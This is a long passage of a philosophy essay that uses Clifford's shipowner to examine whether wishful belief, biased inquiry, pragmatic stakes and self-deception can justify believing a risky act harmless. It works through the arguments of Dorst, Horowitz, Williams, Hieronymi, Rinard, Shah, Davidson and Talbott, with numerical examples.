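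An owner who expected otherwise could lose money for certain. Suppose his credence in harm is 0.40 today and he is sure it will be 0.20 tomorrow. He would pay 0.40 for a bet on harm today and sell it back for 0.20 tomorrow. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a similar guaranteed loss from three bets placed at different times.

The principle concerns the average, so a survey can still be likely to reassure him. A superficial survey might have a 90% chance of lowering his credence to 0.35 and a 10% chance of raising it to 0.85. He would probably come away a little calmer, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 0.40, which is his credence before the survey.

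This limits how likely an honest inquiry is to make the voyage permissible under a belief-based rule. Suppose someone follows a rule that permits the voyage if his credence in harm is no more than 0.01. His credence in a harmless voyage is now 0.60 and would have to reach 0.99. If the chance of reaching it is c, his expected future credence is at least 0.99 times c. That expectation must equal his current credence of 0.60, so c is at most about 0.61. This limit holds even if he plans to stop inquiring at the first good news.

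If he instead spends an evening on comforting thoughts, he may know beforehand that he will finish it much more confident. He then cannot regard the change as a response to evidence, unless one of the principle's assumptions fails. The principle assumes that the agent remembers what it learns, knows what its evidence supports and has credences that do not depend on its desires.

### If he can forget

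In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole explain why a rational person might want to forget bad news. They consider a person with weak willpower who expects to put off hard work later. He will work harder if he is confident of his abilities, so his present self benefits from keeping his future self confident. Bénabou and Tirole treat this as a game between the two selves. The earlier self receives news about his abilities and can, with some effort, make bad news harder to recall. The later self knows that he tends to do this and takes it into account.

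The owner's motive is different, but he could use the same method. Suppose his surveyor writes a letter only if he finds a fault. A letter would raise the owner's credence in harm from 0.40 to 0.70, silence would lower it to 0.10, and each is equally likely. The owner forgets half the letters he gets. If he later remembers no letter, there is a 0.50 chance that none came and a 0.25 chance that one came and he forgot it, out of a total of 0.75. If he knows his own habit, his credence in harm should then be

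$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.70}{0.75} = 0.30$$

He has a 0.75 chance of ending at 0.30 and a 0.25 chance of remembering a letter and ending at 0.70, so the average is still 0.40. Forgetting helps him when the news is bad, because he is at 0.30 instead of 0.70. But it hurts him when the news is good, because he can no longer be sure that remembering no letter means none came. Bénabou and Tirole find that such positive thinking can make a person better off but can also be self-defeating.

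If the owner forgets every letter and doesn't know that he forgets, his earlier self could have predicted the reassurance. He takes the absence of bad news for good news and always ends at 0.10. But he never holds both attitudes at once, because by the time he thinks the ship safe, he has lost his reason to expect a wreck.

### If he cannot tell what his evidence supports

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that a person can sometimes rationally predict which way her opinion will move. This happens when her evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that she can't be sure how she should respond to it. Searching her mind for something can produce such evidence. If she finds it, she knows that it exists, but if she doesn't, it is hard to say how much her failure proves.

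Suppose a fair coin decides whether a puzzle, a row of letters with gaps, can be completed to make a word. A woman finds the word half the time when there is one. When she finds nothing, she has a faint sense of whether the letters look like a word, and she can't tell how far to trust it. Suppose that her reasonable credence in a solution is then two thirds if there is one and one third if there isn't. Before she starts, her expected credence is

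$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 0.58$$

although her credence is only 0.50 now. She can predict that it will tend to rise. Yet she has no reason to avoid the search, because it will bring her closer to the truth whether or not there is a word. Dorst shows that a series of such steps, each of which a person can expect to make her more accurate, can move her predictably in one direction. He also reports an experiment in which mental searches pushed people's opinions apart.

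The shipowner could exploit this by searching only the unwelcome reports for mistakes. If he finds a mistake, the report clearly loses its force, but if he finds none, he still cannot be sure that there are none. On average, his trust in these reports will fall. Dorst explains confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, in much this way.

Not everyone accepts that such shifts are rational. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox principle, and a reader's comment on the essay asks why anyone would refuse to sell now what she expects to value less a moment later. The dispute is about whether the ambiguity is real. If the woman knew exactly how strong her faint sense was and how reliable it tends to be, she could treat it as one more piece of evidence, and her expected credence would return to 0.50. People do often seem unsure how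 to weigh a hunch, so the exception is hard to dismiss. But it does little to help an owner who merely calms himself, because Dorst's argument covers only steps that a person can expect to make him more accurate.

### If comfort sets his credences

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) drops the assumption that credences are independent of desires. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads to worse decisions and so to worse results later. In the model, a person holds the beliefs that give the highest average well-being over time, counting both effects.

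Such beliefs are nearly always somewhat optimistic, because the pleasure they bring grows in proportion to a small bias, while the loss from worse decisions grows with its square. The loss starts small because a decision slightly different from the best one is almost as good. Suppose that a bias of size b brings pleasure worth b and a loss of 5b². A bias of 0.02 then brings pleasure of 0.02 and a loss of 0.002. At 0.10 the pleasure is 0.10 and the loss is 0.05, which is the best available balance. At 0.20 the loss equals the pleasure. In the model, investors overestimate the return on their investments.

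These people can be coherent. Their credences add up to 1, and they do not expect new evidence to make them more optimistic. Only an observer with more accurate credences would predict their disappointments. The model balances the believer's pleasure against the believer's own losses. An insured owner may lose little if his ship sinks, so he could be far more optimistic than his passengers would want.

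### "This is harmless, but my evidence says otherwise"

Some odd combinations of attitudes don't break the sum rule. The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both parts may be true. This is known as *Moore's paradox*. A shipowner who says "The voyage is harmless, but I don't believe that it is" could be saying something true, since the ship could be sound while he doubts it. But if he believes the whole sentence, he believes the first half, which makes the second half false.

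"This is harmless, but my evidence suggests it isn't" is a different case. The speaker may know what he believes and think that his evidence doesn't support it, which is called *epistemic akrasia*. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2014), Sophie Horowitz argues that this is nearly always irrational. Her main example is a detective, Sam, who works late and correctly concludes from his evidence that Lucy is the thief. He then learns that he often reasons badly when he is so tired. Some philosophers think he should stay confident that Lucy did it, because his evidence does support that, but also believe that his evidence probably doesn't support it, because of what he has learned about himself. Horowitz replies that Sam would then have to think, without good reason, that he had found the thief by luck, from evidence that pointed elsewhere.

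On the other side, Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism*, starts from the view that a belief is rational if it follows the evidence. People can have misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. A person may therefore have strong evidence for a claim and strong evidence that her evidence doesn't support it. If she follows all of it, she will believe the claim and also believe that she shouldn't. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts this mismatch as a consequence of following the evidence.

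Williamson (2014) gives a precise example of the mismatch. An engineer looks at a clock with one hand and no marks on its dial, so she can tell only roughly where the hand points. Suppose it points to position 20 out of 60, and she can rule out everything except 19, 20 and 21, which are equally likely on her evidence. If it had pointed to 19, her evidence would have left 18, 19 and 20. Williamson concludes that she can know the hand is somewhere from 19 to 21 even though it is improbable, on her own evidence, that she knows it.

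Suppose that starting a machine is harmless if the hand is at 19 or 21 and harmful anywhere else. The engineer's credence that it is harmless should be two thirds. But if the hand is at 19, her evidence leaves 18, 19 and 20, and since only 19 is safe, it supports a credence of just one third. The same is true at 21, where only 21 is safe. She should therefore be two thirds confident that starting the machine is harmless, and also two thirds confident that her evidence supports a credence of only one third. She can coherently believe that starting it is probably harmless and that her evidence probably doesn't support that belief. She does not predict harm, because her credence in harm is only one third.

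Horowitz allows exceptions of this kind, in which a person can foresee that her evidence will mislead her. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that Williamson's model needs unusual assumptions about errors of observation. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) offer several more families of counterexamples in *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* and doubt that the exceptions are limited to a few special cases.

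The shipowner's belief is hard to defend on either view. Horowitz would ask why he thinks the ship is safe if his evidence indicates that it isn't, and his only answer is that he wants it to be. Lasonen-Aarnio would let him keep the belief only if his evidence supported it, and the ship's age and frequent need for repairs are evidence against it. Similarly, Christensen (2022), in *Epistemic Akrasia: No Apology Required*, thinks that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational, and that typical ones are irrational for reasons other than the mismatch itself.

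The two views would differ on a careful inspector who has good evidence that the ship is sound but is wrongly persuaded by a respected colleague that his own methods are worthless. Lasonen-Aarnio can defend the inspector's belief that the voyage is harmless. Horowitz would advise him to let his credence follow what he thinks his evidence supports, and he would then no longer believe the voyage harmless. That advice seems safer, because if he ignored it he would be risking other people's lives on reasoning that he himself distrusts.

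### Coherent and wrong

A coherent owner can't be confident both that the voyage is harmless and that it will do harm, but he can restore coherence by giving up either belief. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse to the betting theorem: if a person's betting prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. An owner with a credence of 0.01 in harm and 0.99 in no harm is therefore safe from any such Dutch book, even if his ship is rotten.

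He can also start from a credence that suits him and update it correctly. Suppose two owners get the same letter from the surveyor, and such a letter is 3.5 times as likely if the ship is unsafe as if it is safe. The first owner began with a credence in harm of 0.40, so he moves to 0.70 and keeps his ship in port. The second began at 0.002 and moves to about 0.007. His credence is still below 0.01, so a belief-based rule with that limit allows him to sail.

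The second owner's starting credence, or *prior*, may be low because he has seen many such ships arrive, or because he could not afford a refit. The sum rule and the updating rule apply in the same way in either case. Whether his prior was a mistake depends partly on the disputed Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that any body of evidence makes only one set of credences rational. If the thesis is true, and the two owners had the same evidence before the letter came, at least one of them misjudged that evidence. Permissivists, who reject the thesis, could accept both priors as reasonable. They would then have to object to the second owner on some other ground, such as his reason for holding his prior.

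## Whether wanting to act can be a reason to believe the act harmless

Suppose a shipowner has a suspiciously low credence that sailing will cause harm, and admits why. A refit would ruin him and he wants to sail, so he has decided to believe the ship is sound. Wanting to sail is a good reason to hire a crew, but it is less clear that it can be a reason for a belief. He may be unable to adopt a belief for that reason, and if he can, the belief may still be unjustified.

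### Believing at will

Philosophers call the view that people can choose their beliefs *doxastic voluntarism*. The most extreme form is plainly false, since nobody can simply decide to believe that the film star Clark Gable is president of the United States. The Harvard University seminar handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) lists milder forms, according to which a person can choose what to believe when the evidence leaves the matter open, or when she thinks the benefits of believing are decisive.

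In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible. Most people cannot blush at will either, but we can imagine someone who could. Williams thought that we cannot even imagine this for belief, because beliefs "aim at truth", meaning roughly that to believe something is to take it to be true. Applied to the shipowner, his argument goes like this:

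1. If the owner could believe at will, he could give himself the belief that his ship is sound whether or not it was true.
2. He could do so in full awareness of what he was doing.
3. But he could not then think of what he was producing as a belief, because a belief purports to represent how things are.

Williams also argued that a person could not keep a belief while knowing that he had acquired it at will. If the owner willed himself to believe that the ship was sound, he could keep believing it only if he thought he had not willed the belief, and the same would be true of any other belief he willed. But anyone who can believe at will must know that he can, and it is hard to see how he could know this if he had to deny having done it every time.

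Both arguments have gaps. Premise 1 does not apply to someone who can choose a belief only when the evidence is evenly balanced, because he is not choosing regardless of the truth. The phrase "whether or not it is true" is also ambiguous, as noted in the handout. Choosing a belief in this way might mean choosing to have a belief that ignores the truth, which does sound impossible, or choosing an ordinary belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, which is all that the owner wants to do. As for the second argument, people know that they forget things even though they can never name something they still can't remember.

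Jonathan Bennett illustrates the last point with an invented community, Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something because they think it would be good to believe it, and then forget how they came by the belief. They can do this only with claims for which they already saw some evidence, and only if the forgetting would not disrupt the rest of their beliefs too much. A Credamite who is told that he willed a belief either rejects the story or loses the belief. Credamites know that they sometimes believe at will, but they never hold a belief while remembering that they willed it.

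A shipowner in Credam could therefore believe his ship was sound because he wanted to sail, but only if he didn't know that this was why he believed it. Oya (2018), in *W. K. Clifford and William James on Doxastic Norms*, claims that there can be no norms for forming beliefs unless we have some power to choose them. That seems too strong. Clifford objects to how the owner treated his doubts, and the owner could have ordered an overhaul whether or not he could believe at will.

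### A reward for believing

In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), Pamela Hieronymi accepts that the Credamites refute Williams's argument as he stated it, but still thinks nobody could believe something in the way one raises a hand. She thinks speed is irrelevant to this difference. Cooking dinner is voluntary even though it takes many steps, and a device that instantly gave people useful beliefs would only make an indirect method quicker.

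She looks instead at what a reason is. A fact becomes a reason by bearing on a question, and it is easy to confuse whether something is true with whether it would be good to believe it. In her example from *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), a man who is a terrible liar will be killed unless he testifies convincingly that the butler committed a crime. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it, so if the man finds this evidence convincing, he thereby believes the butler guilty. If he is convinced by the threat, he believes only that it would be good to believe the butler guilty, and he may start looking for a way to bring that belief about.

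The owner is in the same position. Being able to sail without paying for a refit bears on whether it would suit him to believe the ship is sound. He can be completely convinced that the belief would suit him and still have no view about the condition of the hull.

Sometimes a wish is evidence about what is true. Hieronymi imagines interviewing people to run a propaganda campaign and finding that one candidate has made you want to believe she is the best. Your wish is some evidence that she is good at propaganda. Likewise, an experienced nurse might have learned that she feels inclined to give a certain drug only when the patient can tolerate it. The owner's wish is different because it comes from the size of the repair bill, which is, if anything, evidence that the ship is in poor condition.

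Hieronymi's distinction explains why a reward is the wrong kind of reason for belief, but it does not separate strong reasons of the right kind from weak ones. Clifford's shipowner never tells himself that the ship must be sound because repairs are expensive. He thinks about the storms she has survived, which is the right kind of reason but a weak one. His wish to save money makes that reason look stronger to him than it is, so a ban on believing for rewards would not stop him from believing the ship is sound.

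### The case for practical reasons

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the best-known argument for believing something because believing it would benefit you. In his wager, a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses something finite if not. Any probability above zero that God exists, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected gain. Pascal imagines a reader who protests that he cannot make himself believe, and advises him to live as believers do until belief follows.

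Thomas Kelly's *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002) shows that this kind of indirect control is common. Someone who stands to win money for believing that his office lights are on can switch them on. A parent who is too worried to sleep can phone to check that a child has arrived. Neither is deceiving himself. A shipowner who wants to believe his ship is sound can likewise refit it.

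William James's 1896 reply to Clifford, "The Will to Believe", sets conditions on believing beyond the evidence. Both options must be live, meaning that the person could seriously believe either. The choice must also be momentous, forced (there is no way to avoid choosing), and impossible for the intellect to settle. James mainly had religious belief in mind, but he also pointed to cases in which believing something helps make it true, as when a person wins a friend by trusting that the friend likes him.

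The philosopher Susanna Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, goes further than James. Her principle of *Equal Treatment* applies the same standard to beliefs as to everything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the highest expected value, so is believing something. She allows that evidence usually matters, because true beliefs are usually useful. But a patient may be more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will, and Rinard thinks it perverse to tell her that she should not believe it.

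Opponents often reply that the patient should not believe it but should *get herself* to believe it. Rinard, in *Equal Treatment for Belief*, answers that nobody can follow both pieces of advice. Some opponents then say that she should only *try* to believe it, and Rinard tests that with a story about two mines. A billionaire will rescue the miners in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even, and the evidence is neutral on whether it is. Both captains try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds and his miners live, but Captain Bellwether fails and his miners die. If each captain should have tried to believe but should not have believed, then Bellwether did everything right and Merriweather did not, which seems backwards.

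The story is persuasive partly because nothing else Merriweather does will depend on whether the number of stars is even. If a second billionaire asked him to bet the miners' lives that the number is even, he would do much better without his new belief. A belief that a voyage is harmless is dangerous in the same way, because the owner will act on it.

### The evidentialist reply

*Evidentialists* hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. Kelly accepts that it can be rational to cause oneself to have a belief, but denies that this makes the belief rational. An athlete with overwhelming evidence that she will do badly is rational to expect this, even if the expectation itself hurts her performance. According to Gava, in *Shah, A New Argument for Evidentialism*, Kelly argues that a belief cannot be based on practical reasons. Gava also mentions an obvious objection, that this describes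 how people are and might not tell us what they have reason to believe.

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, tries to close that gap. He starts from *transparency*: when we consider whether to believe that it is snowing, we look outside, because the question whether to believe it gives way to the question whether it is true. His argument has three steps:

1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe a claim only if she could believe the claim for that reason.
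2. She could believe it for that reason only if the consideration could move her when she deliberates about whether to believe the claim.
3. Because of transparency, only considerations that bear on whether the claim is true can move her in this way.

It follows that only evidence can be a reason for belief. Richard Foley, who thinks benefits can be reasons too, would reject the link between reasons and deliberation. He grants that an offer of a million dollars won't persuade anyone that the earth is flat, but says it still gives them a good economic reason to believe it. Shah replies that transparency needs an explanation. He thinks the best one is that a belief is by its nature correct only if it is true, and anyone who accepts this explanation is committed to the link Foley rejects.

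Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, deny that such a standard of correctness explains transparency. *A new argument for pragmatism?* argues that the link between reasons and deliberation is a problem for evidentialists too. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, objects that conditions as strict as Kelly's and Shah's would rule out practical reasons for *action*, which both sides accept.

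Rinard also holds that people can believe for practical reasons. A driver who sees a police car uses the brake to slow down, but his reason for slowing down is to avoid a ticket. Similarly, a man whose family will break up unless he believes in God might seek out religious books and company. These are the means by which he comes to believe, and his reason for believing is to keep the family together. An evidentialist can reply that this is his reason for *getting himself* to believe, so the example doesn't settle the dispute. Rinard herself thinks that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

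### When other people bear the risk

The shipowner's belief is unjustified on all of these views, though for different reasons. For an evidentialist, the money saved by skipping a refit is no evidence about the condition of the hull. Pascal's argument concerns a gambler who risks his own future, so it doesn't justify the belief of an owner who risks other people's.

The belief does not meet James's conditions either. A surveyor can examine the hull and settle the question on intellectual grounds, or at least get much closer to an answer. The choice is not forced, because the owner can suspend judgment and keep the ship in port. Even if he had to decide at once whether to sail, he would not have to decide whether to believe the ship is safe. James claims that each of us has a right to believe "at our own risk", and that right does not entitle the owner to risk his passengers' lives.

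One of James's cases does apply here. Suppose a surgeon's hand shakes when she doubts herself, so that she would harm the patient 10% of the time if she doubted and 4% of the time if she were confident. Her confidence then helps make the operation safer. *Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015) uses cases like this, where the truth of a claim depends on someone's believing it, against Williams. But the surgeon's confidence justifies a credence in harm of 4%, no lower, and the argument doesn't extend to cases where confidence has no effect on the outcome, such as whether a ship's hull is sound.

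Equal Treatment looks like the view most favourable to the owner. Suppose that a safe voyage is worth 1 and a wreck costs 99, counting everyone's interests, and that his evidence supports a credence in harm of 0.05. If he comes to believe the voyage harmless, he will sail, and the expected value of that is

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 99 = -4$$

If he doesn't, the ship stays in port, which is worth 0. So he should not believe it, even if the comfort of believing is worth something to him. He has to work this out with his current credence, because he is trying to assess the value of the lower credence he hopes to acquire. Rinard reasons the same way about racial profiling, counting the damage a belief does to other people as a reason against holding it.

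The answer changes if only the owner's interests count. With insurance, he might lose just 3 in a wreck, and sailing would then be worth 0.95 − 0.15, or 0.80, to him. Equal Treatment allows this calculation because it requires only that beliefs and actions be held to the same standard. But by that standard he could also send the ship out while openly admitting the danger, so his fault is ignoring the passengers, not his view of belief. People easily ignore others' interests without noticing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler warned that partiality to oneself can lead a man into oppression and injustice with no real sense that he is doing wrong.

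### Stakes and the evidence that belief requires

Practical considerations might affect what we ought to believe without being reasons for belief. *Reasons and belief* (Fogal 2024) distinguishes this view, *pragmatic encroachment*, from the view that they are such reasons. In the usual version of pragmatic encroachment, practical considerations change how much evidence a belief needs.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath describe a traveller in Boston who overhears that his train stops at Foxboro. If he has no interest in Foxboro, overhearing this seems enough for him to believe it. If his career depends on getting there, he ought to check. They conclude that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to act as though it were true. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder reach a similar result from their account of belief, on which believing a claim means being disposed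 to treat it as true in one's reasoning and so ignore the chance that it is false. This is reasonable unless ignoring that chance could lead to a disastrous choice.

A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Let p be the credence in harm, B the benefit if all goes well, and H the net loss if harm occurs. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)B - pH > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

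With B = 1 and H = 99, the limit is 1 in 100, or 1%. The owner is 95% confident that the voyage will be safe, but the remaining 5% is five times the limit. If he were instead towing an empty barge, with H = 4, the limit would be 1 in 5, well above his 5%.

On Fantl and McGrath's view, these limits also apply to belief, so the credence needed to believe an action harmless is higher when it could hurt someone. The owner may believe that towing the barge is harmless only if his credence in its safety is above 0.80. For a ship full of passengers, it must be above 0.99.

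The threshold for belief depends on whose losses H includes. If it includes only the owner's, his insurance lowers the threshold to 0.75, and the less he cares about his passengers, the less evidence he needs to be justified in believing them safe. Views on which *moral* stakes matter avoid this result. Sarah Moss argues that when a belief about someone rests on statistics about a group, we may be morally required to keep in mind that this person could be an exception, and that we then cannot simply believe the generalization applies. Rima Basu thinks that some beliefs themselves wrong people, such as a waiter's belief that a black diner will tip badly. The passengers' lives are moral stakes whether or not the owner cares about them, even though believing the ship safe doesn't insult anyone aboard.

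The main objection to all these views is that stakes are not evidence. Suppose two men have equally sound barges and identical surveys, but only one is carrying passengers. It would be odd for the man with passengers to tell the other, "You may believe that your barge will arrive, but I may not believe it of mine, which is just as safe." Critics think the two men should have the same credence and the same belief, and that only their actions should differ. The formula already explains why their actions should differ, without using the concept of belief.

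This objection is strong if belief has no function once we have credences. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, attributes that position to "radical Bayesians", but proposes that belief serves to track what a person would accept as a reason and helps people coordinate. The barge owner who tells families that the crossing is safe invites them to rely on that claim, which is a good reason for him to hold it to a higher standard. But the critics seem right that his credence and the stakes are enough for deciding whether to sail.

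### Where the wish to act belongs

The formula does give the benefits of acting a legitimate role. If the voyage were worth 11 instead of 1, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from 1% to 10%, and a 5% risk would be worth taking. This assumes that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Anyone who thinks passengers have a right not to be endangered for someone else's profit will set a lower limit. If stakes affect belief as well, the larger benefit also lowers the probability of safety needed to believe the voyage harmless, from 0.99 to 0.90. But the benefit must be real, and a strong desire to sail does not make the voyage more valuable to anyone else.

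The benefit also must not change p, the credence in harm. Suppose that a safe voyage is worth 1 and a harmful one −99, and that the owner persuades himself to lower his credence in harm from 5% to 0.5%. Sailing is then worth 0.50 by his new estimate, but still −4 by the 5% that the evidence supports. He has counted his wish to sail twice, as a benefit and as evidence that the ship is safe.

An agent with a good enough reason to act does not need to believe the act harmless. For example, a captain in a burning port has an unsound ship and a crowd of refugees who will almost certainly die if they stay. A successful escape has a value of 90, and a wreck has a value of only −10 because few of those who drown would have survived ashore. He should therefore sail as long as his credence in harm is below 0.90. If it is 0.60, the expected value of sailing is 36 − 6, or 30, so he should sail even though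 he expects the ship to sink. It is better that he expects this, because a captain who thought the voyage harmless might leave the lifeboats behind to make room.

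## Deceiving oneself on purpose

A captain with a good enough reason to sail can admit the danger and sail anyway. A false belief is more useful to a shipowner who only wants to avoid a repair bill and would never knowingly drown anyone. Suppose he has read a surveyor's report and believes that the voyage will drown people. He might try to deceive himself into believing that the voyage is safe, just as he might deceive a passenger.

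Someone who deceives a passenger about a ship's safety believes the ship is unsafe and intentionally gets her to believe it is safe. Many philosophers have modelled self-deception on cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), the model distinguishes self-deception from honest mistakes and makes sense of the common view that self-deceivers are responsible for what they believe. But it requires one person to be both the liar and the victim, which leads to two paradoxes.

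### The two paradoxes

The *static paradox* is about the owner's state of mind:

1. A deceiver believes that a claim is false and causes his victim to believe it.
2. A self-deceiver is both deceiver and victim.
3. So the self-deceived owner believes both that his ship is unsafe and that it is safe.
4. But nobody can believe a claim and its denial at the same time.

The *dynamic paradox* is about how he could get into that state:

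1. Deceiving someone is intentional, and people know what they are doing when they act intentionally.
2. So the owner knows that he is trying to make himself believe something false.
3. But a trick does not work on someone who knows about it.

Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, imagines Parker, a neurologist who specialises in Parkinson's disease. His hands tremble, he stumbles over nothing, and the disease runs in his family, but he blames his symptoms on stress at work. If Parker is lying to himself, he has to recognise the symptoms to explain them away, but he also has to miss their meaning to believe his explanation.

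The philosopher Mary Haight concluded that literal self-deception cannot happen. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, instead rejects the model that treats deceiving oneself like deceiving another person. He explains most cases by the biasing effect of desire, which requires neither an intention to deceive nor a pair of contradictory beliefs. Anyone who wants to maintain that self-deception is intentional has to find a mistake in the reasoning behind the paradoxes.

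The shipowner has to start out believing that the ship is unsafe and end up believing that it is safe, but he need not ever believe both at once. If he does, he may not be aware of both beliefs together. People may also sometimes do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them.

### Keeping the beliefs apart

Donald Davidson, in "Deception and Division" (1986), accepts that a self-deceiver has both beliefs at once. On Davidson's account, the owner's belief that the ship is unsafe motivates him to make himself believe the opposite. He might ignore the surveyor's report or search for evidence against it.

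Davidson thinks this is possible because holding two contradictory beliefs is different from believing a contradiction. The owner can believe that the ship is safe and also believe that it is not safe, without believing that it is both. Something in his mind has to keep the two beliefs apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson compared this condition to a brain with "a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy", but he denied that the divided mind contains two agents.

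This explains how the state could be possible, but it doesn't make the state rational. If the owner's credences in a safe voyage and an unsafe one are both above one half, they still add up to more than 1, whether or not he notices. Davidson would accept this, since he set out to explain irrationality. A harder question for him is what the division consists of. John Barnden, in a commentary on Mele, objects that accounts like Davidson's treat the mind as a physical space with regions and borders, which is a common metaphor but not a description of how minds work. José Luis Bermúdez suggests more simply that people's memory searches are limited, so nobody compares each of their beliefs with all the others.

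David Pears divides the mind more deeply, positing a subsystem that forms around the owner's wish to believe that his ship is safe. This subsystem is a separate centre of agency and is rational from its own point of view. It wants the rest of the mind to form the belief, so it stops the thought "there is no good reason to believe this" from interfering. This removes the dynamic paradox, because the subsystem knows about the deception and the rest of the mind does not.

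Encyclopedia.com's article *Self-Deception* cites an objection from Mark Johnston, who asks why the subsystem should be interested in the deception. The owner gets comfort from believing that his ship is safe, but a subsystem that knows it is not safe would get none. Perhaps the subsystem acts for the good of the whole person, like a doctor who hides a diagnosis. But then a protector inside the owner is lying to him, and it is unclear why anyone should blame the owner for the lie.

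Jean-Paul Sartre had already raised a more general problem in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), where he criticized Sigmund Freud's idea of a censor that keeps unwelcome thoughts out of consciousness. Sartre argued that the censor can pick out the right thoughts only if it knows what they are and knows that it must hide them. If the censor belongs to the same consciousness as the person, then one mind both knows and does not know the truth, and the paradox remains. If the censor is separate, then it is deceiving the person, which is not self-deception.

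This is a serious objection to Pears, whose subsystem knows what it is hiding. It less clearly defeats Davidson, whose account has no censor. An owner who read one report and then put it out of his mind might need nothing to maintain the division. But if a new letter from the surveyor arrives every week and he always manages to evade it, something in him has to recognise which letters threaten his belief.

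One reply to Sartre is that recognising a threat need not involve knowing what it is. People pull a hand away from a hot pan before they form a belief about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions controversial psychological research that seems to show people pursuing goals flexibly without being conscious of them. If that research holds up, an unconscious process could steer the owner away from bad news without a second agent who understands it. Critics doubt that the research applies to self-deception.

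### A plan that the planner forgets

Roy Sorensen and Bermúdez avoid both paradoxes by spreading the deception over time. An official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget within a few months what she has done. When investigators question her a year later, she reads her own forgeries and concludes that she was not involved. She has deceived herself on purpose, but she never held both beliefs at once, and she no longer knew about the deception by the time it worked.

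Some plans can succeed even if the planner remembers them. An atheist who decides to make himself believe in God may later remember his plan and think that God's grace led him to the truth by an odd route. Bermúdez adds that the plan need not be to believe something false. The owner might intend only to believe that his ship is safe, whether or not it is. If he spends a month among cheerful captains, he may then think their evidence was good enough to have convinced him even without the plan.

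Sartre's objection does not apply to these cases, since nothing has to hide the truth from the official once she has forgotten it. But they are unlike most self-deception. Critics point out that the person often shows none of the usual tension, and that people also seem to deceive themselves in an instant, as when a philosopher reads an accurate and damning referee's report and still thinks her article is excellent. Robert Audi calls cases like the official's "self-caused deception" rather than self-deception, because the person may end up with a wholehearted belief based on evidence that would convince anybody.

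An owner who forged a clean survey and then forgot doing so would be to blame for the forgery. But like the owner who forgot his surveyor's letters, he would no longer predict harm by the time the ship sailed.

### Talbott's single, coherent self

In *Intentional self-deception in a single coherent self*, Talbott (1995) argues that an undivided person can have good reason to bias his own thinking. On his account, the person intends only to bias his thinking in favour of a belief, not to deceive himself, and he need not know that he has this intention. Talbott counts an action as intentional if it depends on the agent's beliefs and desires in a way that responds to evidence and reasoning, even if none of this is conscious.

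In a summary of the argument that appeared with Mele's article, Talbott defines a desire to believe something *regardless of whether it is true*. A person with this desire would prefer to believe the claim whether it is true or false, while someone who wants an accurate belief would prefer to believe it only if it is true.

Suppose the owner pays for a refit if he does not believe the ship is safe. This outcome is worth 4 to him whether or not the ship needed the refit.

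| | The ship is safe | The ship is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| He believes it is safe | 10 | 5 |
| He does not believe it | 4 | 4 |

His credence that the ship is safe is 0.4. If he thinks honestly about the evidence, he has a 0.5 chance of coming to believe that the ship is safe if it is, and a 0.1 chance if it is not. If he biases his thinking, the chances rise to 0.9 and 0.6. Biasing therefore makes the belief more likely by 0.4 if the ship is safe and by 0.5 if it is unsafe, and the expected gain is

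$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times (10 - 4) + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times (5 - 4) = 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26$$

Both terms are positive, so he should bias his thinking whatever his credence is. This assumes that biasing works, has little downside in itself and does not affect the condition of the ship. Talbott thinks the assumptions he needs are usually uncontroversial.

The argument also explains why people do not believe everything they want to be true. In Talbott's example, a driver speeding down a steep mountain road hears frightening noises when he presses the brake. He badly wants the brakes to work but is unlikely to persuade himself that they do. If falsely believing that they work would leave him 1,000 worse off than not believing it, the second term in the sum would be −300 instead of 0.30.

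Mele replies that differences in preference could have this effect without any intention. A strong desire to avoid a fatal mistake could keep the driver's other desires from biasing him. Talbott's best evidence to the contrary is how resourceful self-deceivers are in resisting the conclusion that they hold a belief because they want to hold it, whether or not it is true. He thinks an unintentional mechanism would not produce such resourcefulness.

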